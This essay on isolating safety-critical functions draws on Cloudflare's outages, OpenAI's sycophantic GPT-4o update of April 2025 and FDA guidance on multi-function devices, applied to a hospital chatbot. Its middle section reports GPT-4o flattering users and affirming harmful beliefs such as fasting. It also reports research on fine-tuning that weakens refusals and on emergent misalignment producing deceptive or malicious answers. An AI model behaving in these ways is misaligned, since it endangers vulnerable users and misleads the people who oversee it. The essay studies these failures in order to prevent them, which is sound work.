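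Sculley and colleagues recommend a similar check, which compares the distribution of a model's predictions with the distribution of observed outcomes. They also suggest limits on automated actions that trigger an alarm, for example when a system blocks far more requests than usual. Such an alarm could have warned customers on the old proxy.

A system should also never use zero to represent a missing score. If the old proxy had marked its scores as missing, each customer could have decided in advance how to handle requests that had no score.

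### What else stopped working

The crash spread to services that have little to do with bots.

| What failed | Why |
|---|---|
| Workers KV, a data store | Its requests went through the core proxy |
| Access, which controls logins to customers' internal applications | It relied on the core proxy and Workers KV |
| Logging in to the dashboard where customers change their settings | The login page used Turnstile, a test for bots that no longer loaded |
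| The speed of Cloudflare's responses | Debugging tools used a lot of processor time to add details to each error |
| The dashboard again, from 14:40 to 15:30 | A backlog of login attempts and retries overwhelmed it after the repair |

The debugging tools made the outage worse because they took processor time from customer traffic when errors were most common. A fixed limit on their processor use would have prevented this. The login backlog resembled the retry storms that Google describes, and it ended when Cloudflare enabled the dashboard's systems to handle more requests at once.

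Some customers bypassed Cloudflare during the outage by changing their DNS records, which direct visitors to a server's address. X, the social network, did so at about 13:40. This restored its service but without Cloudflare's bot protection, and the network delay measured from Tokyo rose from 1.2 ms to 112 ms. Because of the login failure, customers who needed the dashboard to make this change and were not already logged in had no easy way to do so.

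*Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's repair plan, says the company's security systems also kept its own employees from reaching some of the tools they needed, and that some internal tools were down. Engineers reduced the damage at about 13:05 by letting Workers KV and Access bypass the failing proxy. Cloudflare has since built backup login routes for 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in April 2026.

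A hospital should trace the same dependencies for its nurses. If nurses log in to the alert screen through the service that patients use for bookings, a fault in that service could lock the nurses out while crisis detection is still working.

### Coupling through data

Sculley and colleagues call an input an "unstable data dependency" if its behaviour can change over time, for example because another team owns it. The permission change fits this description. It made the database's query results more complete, but the feature-file program depended on the incomplete results.

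They also describe "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge. The feature-file program is a looser match, since it read a database's description of its tables rather than a model's output. Prince mentions old assumptions behind the query but does not say whether the database team knew about the query. Such dependencies are hard to find because few tools can trace which programs use a piece of data the way compilers can for code.

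"Changing anything changes everything" is a claim about models that learn from data, and it is stronger than what the November crash shows. The crash didn't depend on learning, because any program with a fixed limit and no error handling could have failed in the same way. If the limit had been 1,000, though, the file might have loaded and the model might have produced plausible but wrong scores from duplicated inputs, so the crash may have prevented a failure that was harder to notice.

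The hospital could suffer that quieter kind of failure. Suppose its crisis model adds 0.1 to a message's score if the patient has cancelled at least two appointments in the past month. The model counts the entries marked "cancelled" in the booking team's table. To improve its reports, the booking team replaces that label with "cancelled by patient" and "cancelled by clinic", and the count falls to zero for everyone. A message from a patient with two cancellations that scores 0.74 on its wording used to reach 0.84 and trigger an alert at the threshold of 0.8. Now its score stays at 0.74, so no alert is triggered and no nurse sees the message.

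No program crashes, and the booking reports improve. Tests on stored messages also pass if the crisis team saved the old counts with the messages. If the team then retrains the model on the new data, the model will learn to ignore cancellations and rely more on other signals.

Freezing a copy of the input, as Sculley and colleagues suggest, works poorly here because after a month the frozen table would contain no recent cancellations. The hospital should freeze the format instead, with a small program that translates the booking team's new labels into the old format. Access controls on the booking database would also let the booking team see whom to warn.

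The crisis team might not need the table. Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly testing a model with each input left out, to find inputs that add little. If the detector catches almost as many crises without the cancellation count, the team can remove the count and, with it, the dependency on the table.

### Checking internal files like outside input

Programmers usually check data from outside their company but trust files produced inside it. After the outage, Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as user input. Ten years earlier, Sculley and colleagues had recommended that configuration systems make it easy to verify basic facts automatically, and their first example was the number of features used.

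Cloudflare had a limit on that number but no safe response when a file exceeded it. In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that the system would now reject an unreadable file and keep using the previous one, which the company calls "fail stale". If no previous file is available, the proxy fails open. New coding rules also forbid the shortcut that caused the crash, and AI reviewers check all code against them.

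A file from ten minutes ago is probably almost as useful for detecting bots as a new one, but with a file from last month the system could miss many. The system therefore needs an alarm for old files, or it could run on stale data for weeks without anyone noticing.

Simple checks would also miss the hospital's relabelled cancellations, because the table would still have the right columns and data types. The crisis team would need to check the values, for example with an alarm that goes off if the share of patients with two cancellations drops from 4% to zero overnight.

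### Spreading threat data quickly

Cloudflare sent feature files everywhere at once because attackers change their methods often, and delay gives new bots more time. It released software updates more slowly, first to employees, then to free customers and then to growing shares of the rest, and the system could undo them automatically if something went wrong. Configuration changes, by contrast, reached 90% of servers within seconds.

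A rough calculation suggests that releasing files in stages would add little delay. Suppose Cloudflare sends each new file to 1% of traffic for one minute, 10% for the next minute, and then everyone. If the file crashes every proxy that loads it and the system stops the release after the first minute, the disruption equals 0.6 seconds of a full outage. Protection against a new bot reaches all traffic two minutes later than it otherwise would, on top of the existing wait of up to five minutes for the next file.

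*Code Orange* similarly says that near-instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built Snapstone, which releases configuration in stages and watches for problems. It covers data files like the one in the November outage. The company says most internal configuration changes no longer spread instantly, which implies that some still do.

A staged release catches a fault only if the fault affects something the release system monitors. The old proxy's zero scores would not have raised the error rate, so the system would have had to monitor scores as well as errors to stop the file from reaching everyone.

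Cloudflare releases changes to free customers first because their traffic is less critical, but a hospital should not make any group of patients the first to rely on an untested crisis detector. The hospital could instead run the detector on both the old and new data for a while and alert a nurse if either version detects a crisis. This doubles the computation and may produce more false alarms.

### Off switches and separate processes

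Cloudflare also promised more global off switches after the November outage. If engineers had been able to turn off bot scoring at 13:37, when they were confident that the file was the cause, websites might have come back almost an hour sooner.

But an off switch caused the next outage, on 5 December 2025. Cloudflare (2025) explains that its engineers had begun to increase the amount of each request that the firewall could inspect from 128 KB to 1 MB, to protect customers against a vulnerability in React, a popular web framework. They released this change in stages. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Customers did not depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off through a system that updates the whole network within seconds.

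Nobody had used this switch on that type of rule before. The old proxy skipped the rule as intended, then tried to read the skipped rule's results and returned an error. Websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic failed for about 25 minutes. The bug had been in the old proxy's code for years, but was not in the new proxy, which had crashed in November. Cloudflare had not finished the staged-release work it began after the first outage, and it believes that work would have reduced the damage.

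An off switch has to act fast in an emergency, so it can't always be applied in stages. But turning off a testing tool was not urgent, and Cloudflare could have done it in stages. For emergencies, engineers need to test the switch beforehand on every type of component it controls. In the hospital, that would include turning off the booking assistant during a drill and checking that crisis alerts still arrive.

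Cloudflare now runs independent copies of some services, in separate processes, for different groups of customers. One copy of the system that runs customers' own programs serves only free customers. A faulty update to that copy would leave the others working. This separates groups of customers from each other, but a failure in one module can still stop the others in the same copy.

Moving bot detection into its own process would contain a crash there. It would also add some delay to each request, and the proxy would still need a sensible rule for requests without a bot score. In November, the old proxy kept running despite the bad file but still caused customers to block real visitors.

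### What happened after the repairs began

The repair work caused an outage on 20 February 2026. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a service that lets customers use their own internet addresses on Cloudflare's network. Engineers had automated the removal of addresses that customers no longer wanted there, which staff used to do by hand. The new program was supposed to request only the blocks of addresses awaiting deletion, but it sent the filter for them without a value, so it received all blocks and began to delete them.

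The program withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in the 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. The rest were not withdrawn because the program worked through the list gradually. Full recovery came just after 11 pm, about five hours after the first withdrawals, partly because a planned system for restoring earlier states was not yet running. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, notes that Cloudflare was automating a dangerous manual task to reduce risk and ran into an undiscovered bug in the automation.

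As in November, a query returned far more than its author expected, and the next step accepted all of it. Every address block was valid, so checking the validity of each one would not have helped. Cloudflare plans to add a circuit breaker that stops a program when it changes too much too quickly. A hospital could similarly pause any job that edits patient records once it has changed, for instance, 1% of them.

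Cloudflare finished its repair programme in April 2026, and the faults reported since then have been smaller. Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026) describes a hardware failure in Dallas that caused errors for 20 minutes in June, and a certificate bug that appeared twice within a week. Dashboard faults on 12 June and 26 November did not stop website delivery, according to company statements in Exame's *A internet caiu?* (2026) and Albeu's *Cloudflare rikthen funksionimin e panelit të administrimit përpara Black Friday*.

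This is encouraging but weak evidence that the repairs work. Prince called the November outage the company's worst since 2019, so failures of that size were rare even before the changes. The dashboard faults were also an easier test, because the November failure began in the proxy and spread to the dashboard.

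## GPT-4o's April 2025 update: user approval and safe behaviour in the same weights

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update made the model's answers sycophantic, meaning that they pleased the user at the expense of honesty, but it did not cause a crash like the one at Cloudflare. The answers flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

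Training a model to please users and training it to answer safely both adjust the same weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A hospital therefore can't move the model's safe behaviour to another server, as it could with a separate crisis detector.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published two accounts of the update within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training and testing in more detail.

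OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

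Changes that look harmless individually can add up. In a hypothetical case where each of three changes shifts 15% of the total influence from the main signal to user approval, together they shift 45%.

| Rating | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal alone | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| User approval alone | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| After one change (85% main, 15% approval) | 0.755 | 0.645 |
| After all three (55% main, 45% approval) | 0.665 | 0.735 |

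The honest answer still scores higher after any one of the three changes, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem. When all three are combined, the flattering answer scores higher and training makes it more common. The changes in the actual update were of different kinds and may not have combined so simply. OpenAI has not published their proportions, so outsiders can't check its explanation.

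### What the tests showed before release

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company trusted the users' reactions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

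An A/B test can easily miss harm to a small group. Suppose 100,000 people try an update and 100 of them are in crisis. Even if all 100 switched from approving to disapproving, the approval rate would fall by only 0.1 percentage points, and a slight rise in approval among everyone else would hide the drop.

OpenAI also had safety tests that could block a release, but they mostly covered malicious users seeking help to do harm, with some on high-stakes questions about suicide or health. A model could pass these tests and still agree too readily with a vulnerable person who asked for nothing forbidden.

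By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a fault lasting a few days could reach many people.

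### Why flattery can be dangerous

Someone in distress may state a dangerous belief as fact, for instance that their family would be better off without them or that they no longer need their medication, and a sycophantic model agrees. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and received affirmations of hunger. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also discusses the April update in terms of harm to users.

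The thumbs-up signal is least reliable for these users. A person who wants to skip meals may approve of an answer that praises fasting and reject one that suggests seeing a doctor, so training on those clicks would reward the dangerous answer. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help when people later regret advice they liked. But a person who still holds a delusion a month later may still be satisfied with the answers that supported it.

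OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. A feature can therefore become safety-critical because people start using it differently, even if the developer does not change it.

### Why weights have no partitions

In a car, a memory-protection unit can stop the music player from writing to driver assistance memory. A model has no equivalent boundary, because it uses the same weights to write a friendly booking reply and to answer a message about suicide.

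Suppose one weight, *w* = 0.9, affects two scores:

crisis score = w × 1.0 = 0.90, above the alert threshold of 0.8

booking urgency = w × 0.5 = 0.45

The booking team finds that 0.35 would be a better urgency score, so training lowers *w* to 0.7. This corrects the booking score, but the crisis score falls to 0.70 and no longer triggers an alert, an example of "changing anything changes everything" inside a single network. A large model has many other weights that training could adjust instead, but nothing steers training away from the shared weight unless it also includes crisis messages or some other constraint.

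Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked for the weights that refusals depend on. They measured how strongly small changes to each part of a model would affect its refusals of harmful requests and its answers to science questions. For refusals, the most influential direction of change in each part accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity, compared with 27% for science questions. After training on 100 harmless examples, the peak sensitivity in one part of the last layer rose 11.2 times for refusals and 1.2 times for science questions. These results suggest that refusals depend on a narrower mechanism than knowledge does, which would explain why they break more easily.

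The model still seems able to detect harmful requests. When Guo and colleagues made two damaged models begin their answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", the share of unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in one and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the other. They also copied the last layer's activations from a safe model into a damaged one, which restored 96.9% of its tendency to refuse. That result is less informative than it sounds, because the last layer's activations determine the next word almost directly.

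Protecting the narrow mechanism during training might give a model something like a partition. Guo and colleagues recommend work on such protection but have not built it.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that this can weaken safe behaviour even when the examples are harmless. They fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after, they sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers. The share with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

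Guo and colleagues found a larger effect with less data. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples for five passes raised the share of harmful requests it answered unsafely from 6.2% to 75.4%. Examples chosen to conflict least with safety training still raised the share to 52.7%, so removing a few bad examples would not have solved the problem.

Their training was harsher than a careful developer's would be. It changed the weights faster and used smaller batches than the recommended settings in the 2023 study, and Qi and colleagues had already found that both tend to worsen the damage. Llama's score on a general knowledge test also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, which a developer would probably notice before release. The result shows how fragile refusals can be, but 75.4% is a poor estimate of what usually happens.

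### Narrow training can spread harmful behaviour

Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also led it to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to fields such as health, law and car maintenance. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 questions from one field, each paired with a wrong answer, then asked it 44 unrelated questions. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Training on correct answers from the same fields did not have this effect. The researchers also found the effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when they used reinforcement learning to reward bad advice, which is closer to the GPT-4o update, where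 a reward signal changed behaviour.

They traced much of the effect to a few patterns in the model's internal activity. The most influential one is also strongly active on quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the damaged versions safer. A plausible explanation is that the model learns many characters from its training text, and rewarding one kind of bad answer strengthens a character who gives other kinds too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns in four open models, where strengthening individual patterns raised misalignment rates to as much as 62%.

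Results from later studies differ on how common the effect is. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, scored the alignment of models' answers to eight open-ended questions on a scale of 0 to 100. Training on insecure code reduced GPT-4.1's score from 93.3 to 41.9, while training on secure code left it almost unchanged at 93.6. But secure code alone reduced the score of Qwen3, a large open model, from 93.1 to 82.1, so fine-tuning itself caused some of the damage.

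By contrast, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They required the effect to appear in two separate training runs and compared each model with a version trained on secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that the effect depends on seemingly minor properties of the training data. The effect occurs in some models, but a developer can't assume a result from one model will apply to another.

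### The evidence on newer models

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues published a broader test in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026). They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 test items. They left out items from the same field as the training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice would not count as broadly misaligned for giving more of it.

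They express each change as a share of the room a model had to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model gave bad answers 20% of the time before training and 60% afterwards, the shift is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5. The table gives average shifts for five of the models.

| Model | All behaviours | Sycophancy | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.438 | 0.641 |
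| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.127 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.173 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.011 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.005 |

The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least overall. This is encouraging, but the researchers suspect that their training method reached less of Qwen3.8-27B than of the others because that model has an unusual design. Gemma-4-31B changed little on average but shifted a lot on deception. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so another run might give different figures.

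One of the 13 datasets consisted of sycophantic answers. Training on it caused an average shift of 0.33 across the models, not counting changes in sycophancy itself. This is the closest evidence here that rewarding flattery can damage other safe behaviour. But the dataset was much more concentrated than the mixture of signals in GPT-4o's update, and OpenAI has not reported that the update made the model worse at refusing harmful requests.

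Domingues and colleagues found that matched training on good answers caused almost no shift. This seems to conflict with the damage Guo and colleagues found after harmless training, but Domingues and colleagues trained much more gently, going through the data once and updating only small components added to the model.

### A separate model for safety

A safety model with its own weights, like a separate content filter, stays the same when the main model learns from thumbs-up clicks. But it catches only what its developers trained it to catch. A filter for dangerous instructions would probably have passed most of GPT-4o's flattery, because neither the questions nor the answers contained such instructions. The operator would need a classifier for signs of distress or for answers that endorse harmful beliefs.

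In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would start sending some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. Routing lets the everyday model be fast and pleasant while another model handles the difficult conversations, but it depends on a detector to recognise them.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations involves acute distress, and the detector finds 90% of these but also flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations:

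distressed users routed = 1,000 × 90% = 900

distressed users missed = 100

other users routed = 999,000 × 1% = 9,990

The second model would need capacity for about 1.1% of all conversations, only 8% of which would involve acute distress. Some of the other users might be annoyed by a slower or more cautious answer. The 100 missed users would stay with the everyday model, so it must also behave safely.

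Routing also does little to keep the safety model independent of changes to the other model if OpenAI trains both on the same reward signals. A thumbs-up reward that makes one too agreeable could do the same to the other. The safety model should therefore have its own reward signals and release schedule, and OpenAI should not train the detector on feedback clicks that penalise it for interrupting a pleasant chat.

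### Adapters on frozen weights

Developers can leave a model's original weights unchanged and train a small addition called an adapter. The most common kind is LoRA. For a square block of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, a LoRA adapter of a typical size has:

2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 weights, or 1.6% of the original 16.8 million

The model adds the adapter's output to the frozen block's output. A hospital could keep one tested base model, add an adapter for booking appointments, and switch the adapter off for crisis checks, so that those checks run on exactly the original weights.

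While the adapter is on, it can change any behaviour of the model. All 104 fine-tuned versions that Domingues and colleagues tested used adapters, including those with large shifts. Guo and colleagues found that adapters protected safety well when trained on little data, but less well when trained on more. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of unsafe answers was 2.4% after training on 100 harmless examples and 44.8% after 5,000. In Qwen2.5-7B, it rose only from 4.5% to 9.1%, so the risk varies a lot between models.

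Stopping training early may also help. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and looked for the last one without a detectable loss of alignment. On average, these copies had learned 93% of the task. The hospital could use this method only if it tested for safety throughout training, because otherwise it wouldn't know when to stop.

Once someone notices the damage, repairing it often takes few examples. In tests by Wang and colleagues, training on 120 examples of secure code almost completely reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code. After training a model on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to reduce its unsafe answers to 0%. Qi and colleagues instead mixed 1,000 safety examples into the original training, which reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of unsafe answers only from 31.8% to 22.1%. The models and tests differ,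 but it may be better to finish with safety training than to mix it in. Both approaches still require a final test, since a model can relearn the refusals in that test and still behave badly in other ways.

### Tests that can block a release

After the April update, OpenAI changed its release rules so that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

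A sycophancy test might well have stopped the April update. The rule about testers' judgement matters more for the next problem, which may be one that nobody has thought to measure. It is also the hardest rule to keep, because a manager has to delay a product that users like when a few colleagues are uneasy about it. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI follows it. A hospital could reduce the pressure by letting the crisis team, which has no booking targets, stop a release.

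Blocking tests should measure each behaviour separately. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on one set of faulty maths answers scored zero on the eight questions commonly used to test for emergent misalignment, but their deception had shifted by 0.31. Tests of internal activity may give an earlier warning. Wang and colleagues saw the harmful character pattern strengthen when only 5% of the training data was bad, while their behavioural test still showed no misalignment.

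As with the GPU timeouts, even after 3,000 test conversations without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. The hospital can generate the conversations automatically, but simulated patients may behave differently from real ones.

Pinned versions give an operator time to run such tests. Schreiber and Goldstein, for example, used the version of GPT-4o dated 6 August 2024. OpenAI updated ChatGPT without advance notice, so its users had no chance to prepare. OpenAI was able to roll back the update because it had kept the earlier version available. But a pinned model also keeps its faults, and OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o well before April.

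### The case for the model's own judgement

Separate checks may have access to too little of the conversation to judge the risk. A patient might tell the hospital's chatbot that she has given away her cat and written letters to her children, then ask it to cancel all her appointments. A detector that processes one message at a time would treat the last message as a routine cancellation. A model that has processed the whole conversation could recognise the danger and respond gently, while a filter can only block the message or raise an alert. Context also prevents false alarms, such as when a nurse explains her job before asking about overdoses.

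A separate detector can read the whole conversation too, at a higher cost. If a patient sends 20 messages of 50 tokens each, reading each message once takes 1,000 tokens. Rereading all her messages each time she sends a new one takes:

50 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 10,500 tokens

Caching avoids much of the repeated work, so cost alone is a weak reason to limit the detector to one message.

More context does not always improve a model's judgement either. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened generally. The April update also degraded the judgement this approach relies on. The hospital should train its chatbot to respond well to distress, but a detector with its own weights should also read the conversation and be able to alert a nurse by itself.

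### Advertising in ChatGPT

In January 2026, OpenAI announced plans to test advertising in ChatGPT. It said ads would be labelled and separate from answers, would not influence the answers, and would not appear near sensitive topics such as mental health. It also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers.

Users can check whether ads are labelled, and researchers can send messages about depression or self-harm and record whether ads appear. The promise about sensitive topics depends on a classifier, so a missed sign of distress could lead to an ad as well as a poor answer.

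Researchers could also test whether showing ads changes the answers. They would ask the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads, using the same model and settings, and count how often the answers mention an advertiser's brand. If the rate without ads is 20%, about 300 answers from each group would give them an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. Detecting a rise to 22% would take about 6,500 from each group.

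This comparison would miss any influence advertising has through training. If OpenAI rewarded answers that led to more ad clicks or longer conversations, the reward would change the model's weights. If accounts with and without ads used the same model, the change would affect both, and the test would find no difference between them.

The public evidence reviewed here does not indicate that OpenAI does this. To rule it out, an independent auditor would need to see which reward signals OpenAI uses, how heavily it weights each one, and which measures it uses to decide whether to release an update. Separating the advertising system from the model's servers would not be enough, because users who have never seen an ad can also click thumbs-up.

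## US rules for medical devices that mix regulated and other functions

Companies that sell medical devices in the United States have to assess whether a product's other features could interfere with its medical functions, and inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask to see the results. A bedside monitor, for example, may measure a patient's vital signs and also send them to the hospital's records system. The FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) explains how the agency reviews such products. The FDA still listed it as final guidance in August 2026.

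### The legal basis

In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists these kinds, which include software for supporting a health care facility's administration, encouraging a healthy lifestyle and keeping electronic patient records.

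The act also added section 520(o)(2) to the main US law on medical devices, which covers products that combine a device with excluded software. The FDA may not regulate the excluded software as a device, but it may assess how that software affects the device's safety and effectiveness. For example, a billing screen on a heart monitor needs no clearance of its own, but the FDA may check whether the screen delays the monitor's alarm. The section covers only software, but the FDA applies the same approach to hardware.

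The FDA's 2020 guidance is not binding. Where it says "should", the FDA is making a recommendation, and a manufacturer may satisfy the law in another way. However, manufacturers are legally required to validate a device's design, with a risk analysis where appropriate. In February 2024 the FDA published a revision of the quality rules that impose this requirement, incorporating the international standard ISO 13485. The revision took effect in February 2026, so some terms in the guidance are out of date, but the agency considers the old and new requirements substantially similar.

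### What counts as an "other function"

The FDA defines a function as a distinct purpose of a product, so software that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions. A "device function-under-review" is one that the FDA is reviewing before it goes on sale. An "other function" may be one that is not a medical device, a device exempt from this review, or a device for which the FDA has said it does not intend to enforce its rules.

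An "other function" can still affect patient safety. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a phone app checks photos of moles for skin cancer. The phone's camera is an "other function", but a poor picture could lead to a missed cancer.

For convenience features, the FDA looks at a function's effect on another function in the same product, while the EU AI Act's amended definition of a "safety component" depends on the harm a function could do by failing. A booking assistant that only loses appointments when it fails would probably fall outside the EU definition. But if its crash also stopped crisis detection on the same server, a regulator could reasonably argue that its failure endangers health.

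### The FDA's method

The FDA recommends that manufacturers separate the reviewed function from the others as far as possible, for example by dividing the code and the data. Separation makes the function easier to review by itself and less likely to depend on the others. It is easier to achieve early in the design. Where full separation is impossible, the manufacturer should explain the connections in its hazard analysis and add controls to reduce the harm those connections could cause.

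The manufacturer then assesses whether each of the other functions affects the safety or effectiveness of the reviewed function. Shared computing resources and data dependencies get the most attention. A data dependency exists when the reviewed function uses information from another function, so a wrong value can lead to a wrong result even when computing resources are ample.

If the other function affects the reviewed one, the manufacturer judges whether the effect could be harmful. The other function harms safety if, for instance, it creates a new hazard, makes an existing one more severe or weakens a protective measure. It harms effectiveness if it keeps the reviewed function from performing as specified, for example by making it respond too slowly. For security, the FDA advises manufacturers to assume that an attacker may use the other function to disrupt the reviewed one or make it unavailable.

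Another function can benefit the reviewed function, for example by speeding up processing. The manufacturer still has to check that the reviewed function is not impaired when the other function fails.

The amount of paperwork depends on the result.

| Effect on the reviewed function | What the FDA receives before sale | What the manufacturer keeps on file |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing about the other function | The assessment and its reasons |
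| Possibly harmful | A description of the other function, the relevant design documents, the hazard analysis and test results | The same, plus the assessment |
| Beneficial, but not mentioned in the labelling | Nothing about the other function | The assessment and its reasons |
| Beneficial, and mentioned in the labelling | The same documents as for a harmful effect | The same, plus the assessment |

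This gives manufacturers a reason to isolate functions, since a well-separated feature adds almost nothing to the application. It also means a cleared device may contain features the FDA has never assessed. The agency intends to say so in the public summary of its decision.

The first row is the weak point because the manufacturer decides that there is no effect, and the FDA may see the reasoning only if an inspector asks for it. An engineer who does not know about a hidden coupling would honestly report no effect. Hidden couplings do not appear in the design documents, so the manufacturer could find them only by tracing what the reviewed function reads and calls while it runs.

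### The FDA's brain-injury example

One of the FDA's hypothetical products helps decide whether someone has just suffered a traumatic brain injury. It combines recordings of the brain's electrical signals with the person's answers to an electronic questionnaire. The functions under review are recording the signals, analysing them to make the diagnosis, and presenting the results. The other functions are the general-purpose computer and the questionnaire.

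The diagnostic software runs on a shared computer, which may be too slow or otherwise inadequate for it. The manufacturer should test that the computer runs the software adequately, including when errors occur, and that the screen is large enough.

The questionnaire creates a data dependency. If a dazed patient mistakenly taps "no" when asked whether they lost consciousness, the software could miss the injury, even on a faster computer. The FDA expects the manufacturer to show that it has made such mistakes less likely and that the software can detect inaccurate answers. The agency evaluates how the questionnaire and the computer affect the test results, and whether the manufacturer has reduced the risks, but it does not evaluate the questionnaire or the computer themselves.

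In another example, a cosmetic device delivers energy to the patient's body, and an optional phone app uploads treatment records for a doctor to read later. The app cannot transmit data while the device is delivering energy. The FDA therefore treats the app as having no effect on the device, and the manufacturer's application to the agency needs no documents about the app. Running the two functions at different times causes little inconvenience because nobody needs the records immediately. A crisis detector can't use the same method, since patients may write at any moment.

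### Applying the method to the hospital chatbot

Appointment booking looks like administrative support of a health care facility, so it is probably not a medical device. Crisis detection is harder to classify because US law covers products intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease, or for diagnosing other conditions, and a detector of suicide risk could fit that description. The Cures Act also excludes some software that advises health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for its advice. A nurse can read the message that triggered an alert, but no nurse reads the messages that the detector does not flag. The Congressional Research Service notes that developers can have difficulty telling whether their software is a device.

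Suppose a company sells the chatbot to hospitals and the FDA reviews the crisis detector. The table applies the nine questions in the 2020 guidance to a version in which the two share as much as possible.

| Question about the booking function | How it could interfere | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Does it supply data for a critical calculation? | The detector counts cancelled appointments | Remove the count, or check its values |
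| Does the detector rely on its results? | The detector uses the booking model's urgency score | Train the detector without the score |
| Do they share code the detector needs? | The same program shortens every message | Give the detector the original text |
| Can it write to the detector's code or data? | A booking setting overwrites the alert threshold | Restrict who can change the threshold |
| Do they share a screen? | Booking notices push an alert out of view | Show alerts in their own window |
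| Does it affect processing time? | A booking rush delays crisis checks | Reserve processor time |
| Does it affect the memory available? | Long booking conversations fill the memory | Reserve memory |
| Do they share pointers (stored memory addresses)? | A booking bug sends the detector to the wrong data | Run them as separate programs |
| Does the detector need privileges to avoid delays? | The server treats crisis checks like any other request | Put crisis checks first |

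The manufacturer should then test the detector during a surge of simulated bookings and check that alerts reach a nurse's screen within a fixed limit, such as five seconds. It would need separate tests for wrong data.

The FDA says its list is not comprehensive, and the list omits some of the connections that matter most for this chatbot, including a supplier's rate limit, a shared power supply, the nurses' time and model weights. If one model does both jobs, its weights determine much of the behavior that code determines in ordinary software, so a careful manufacturer would treat them as shared code. Retraining that model for bookings would directly change the reviewed function.

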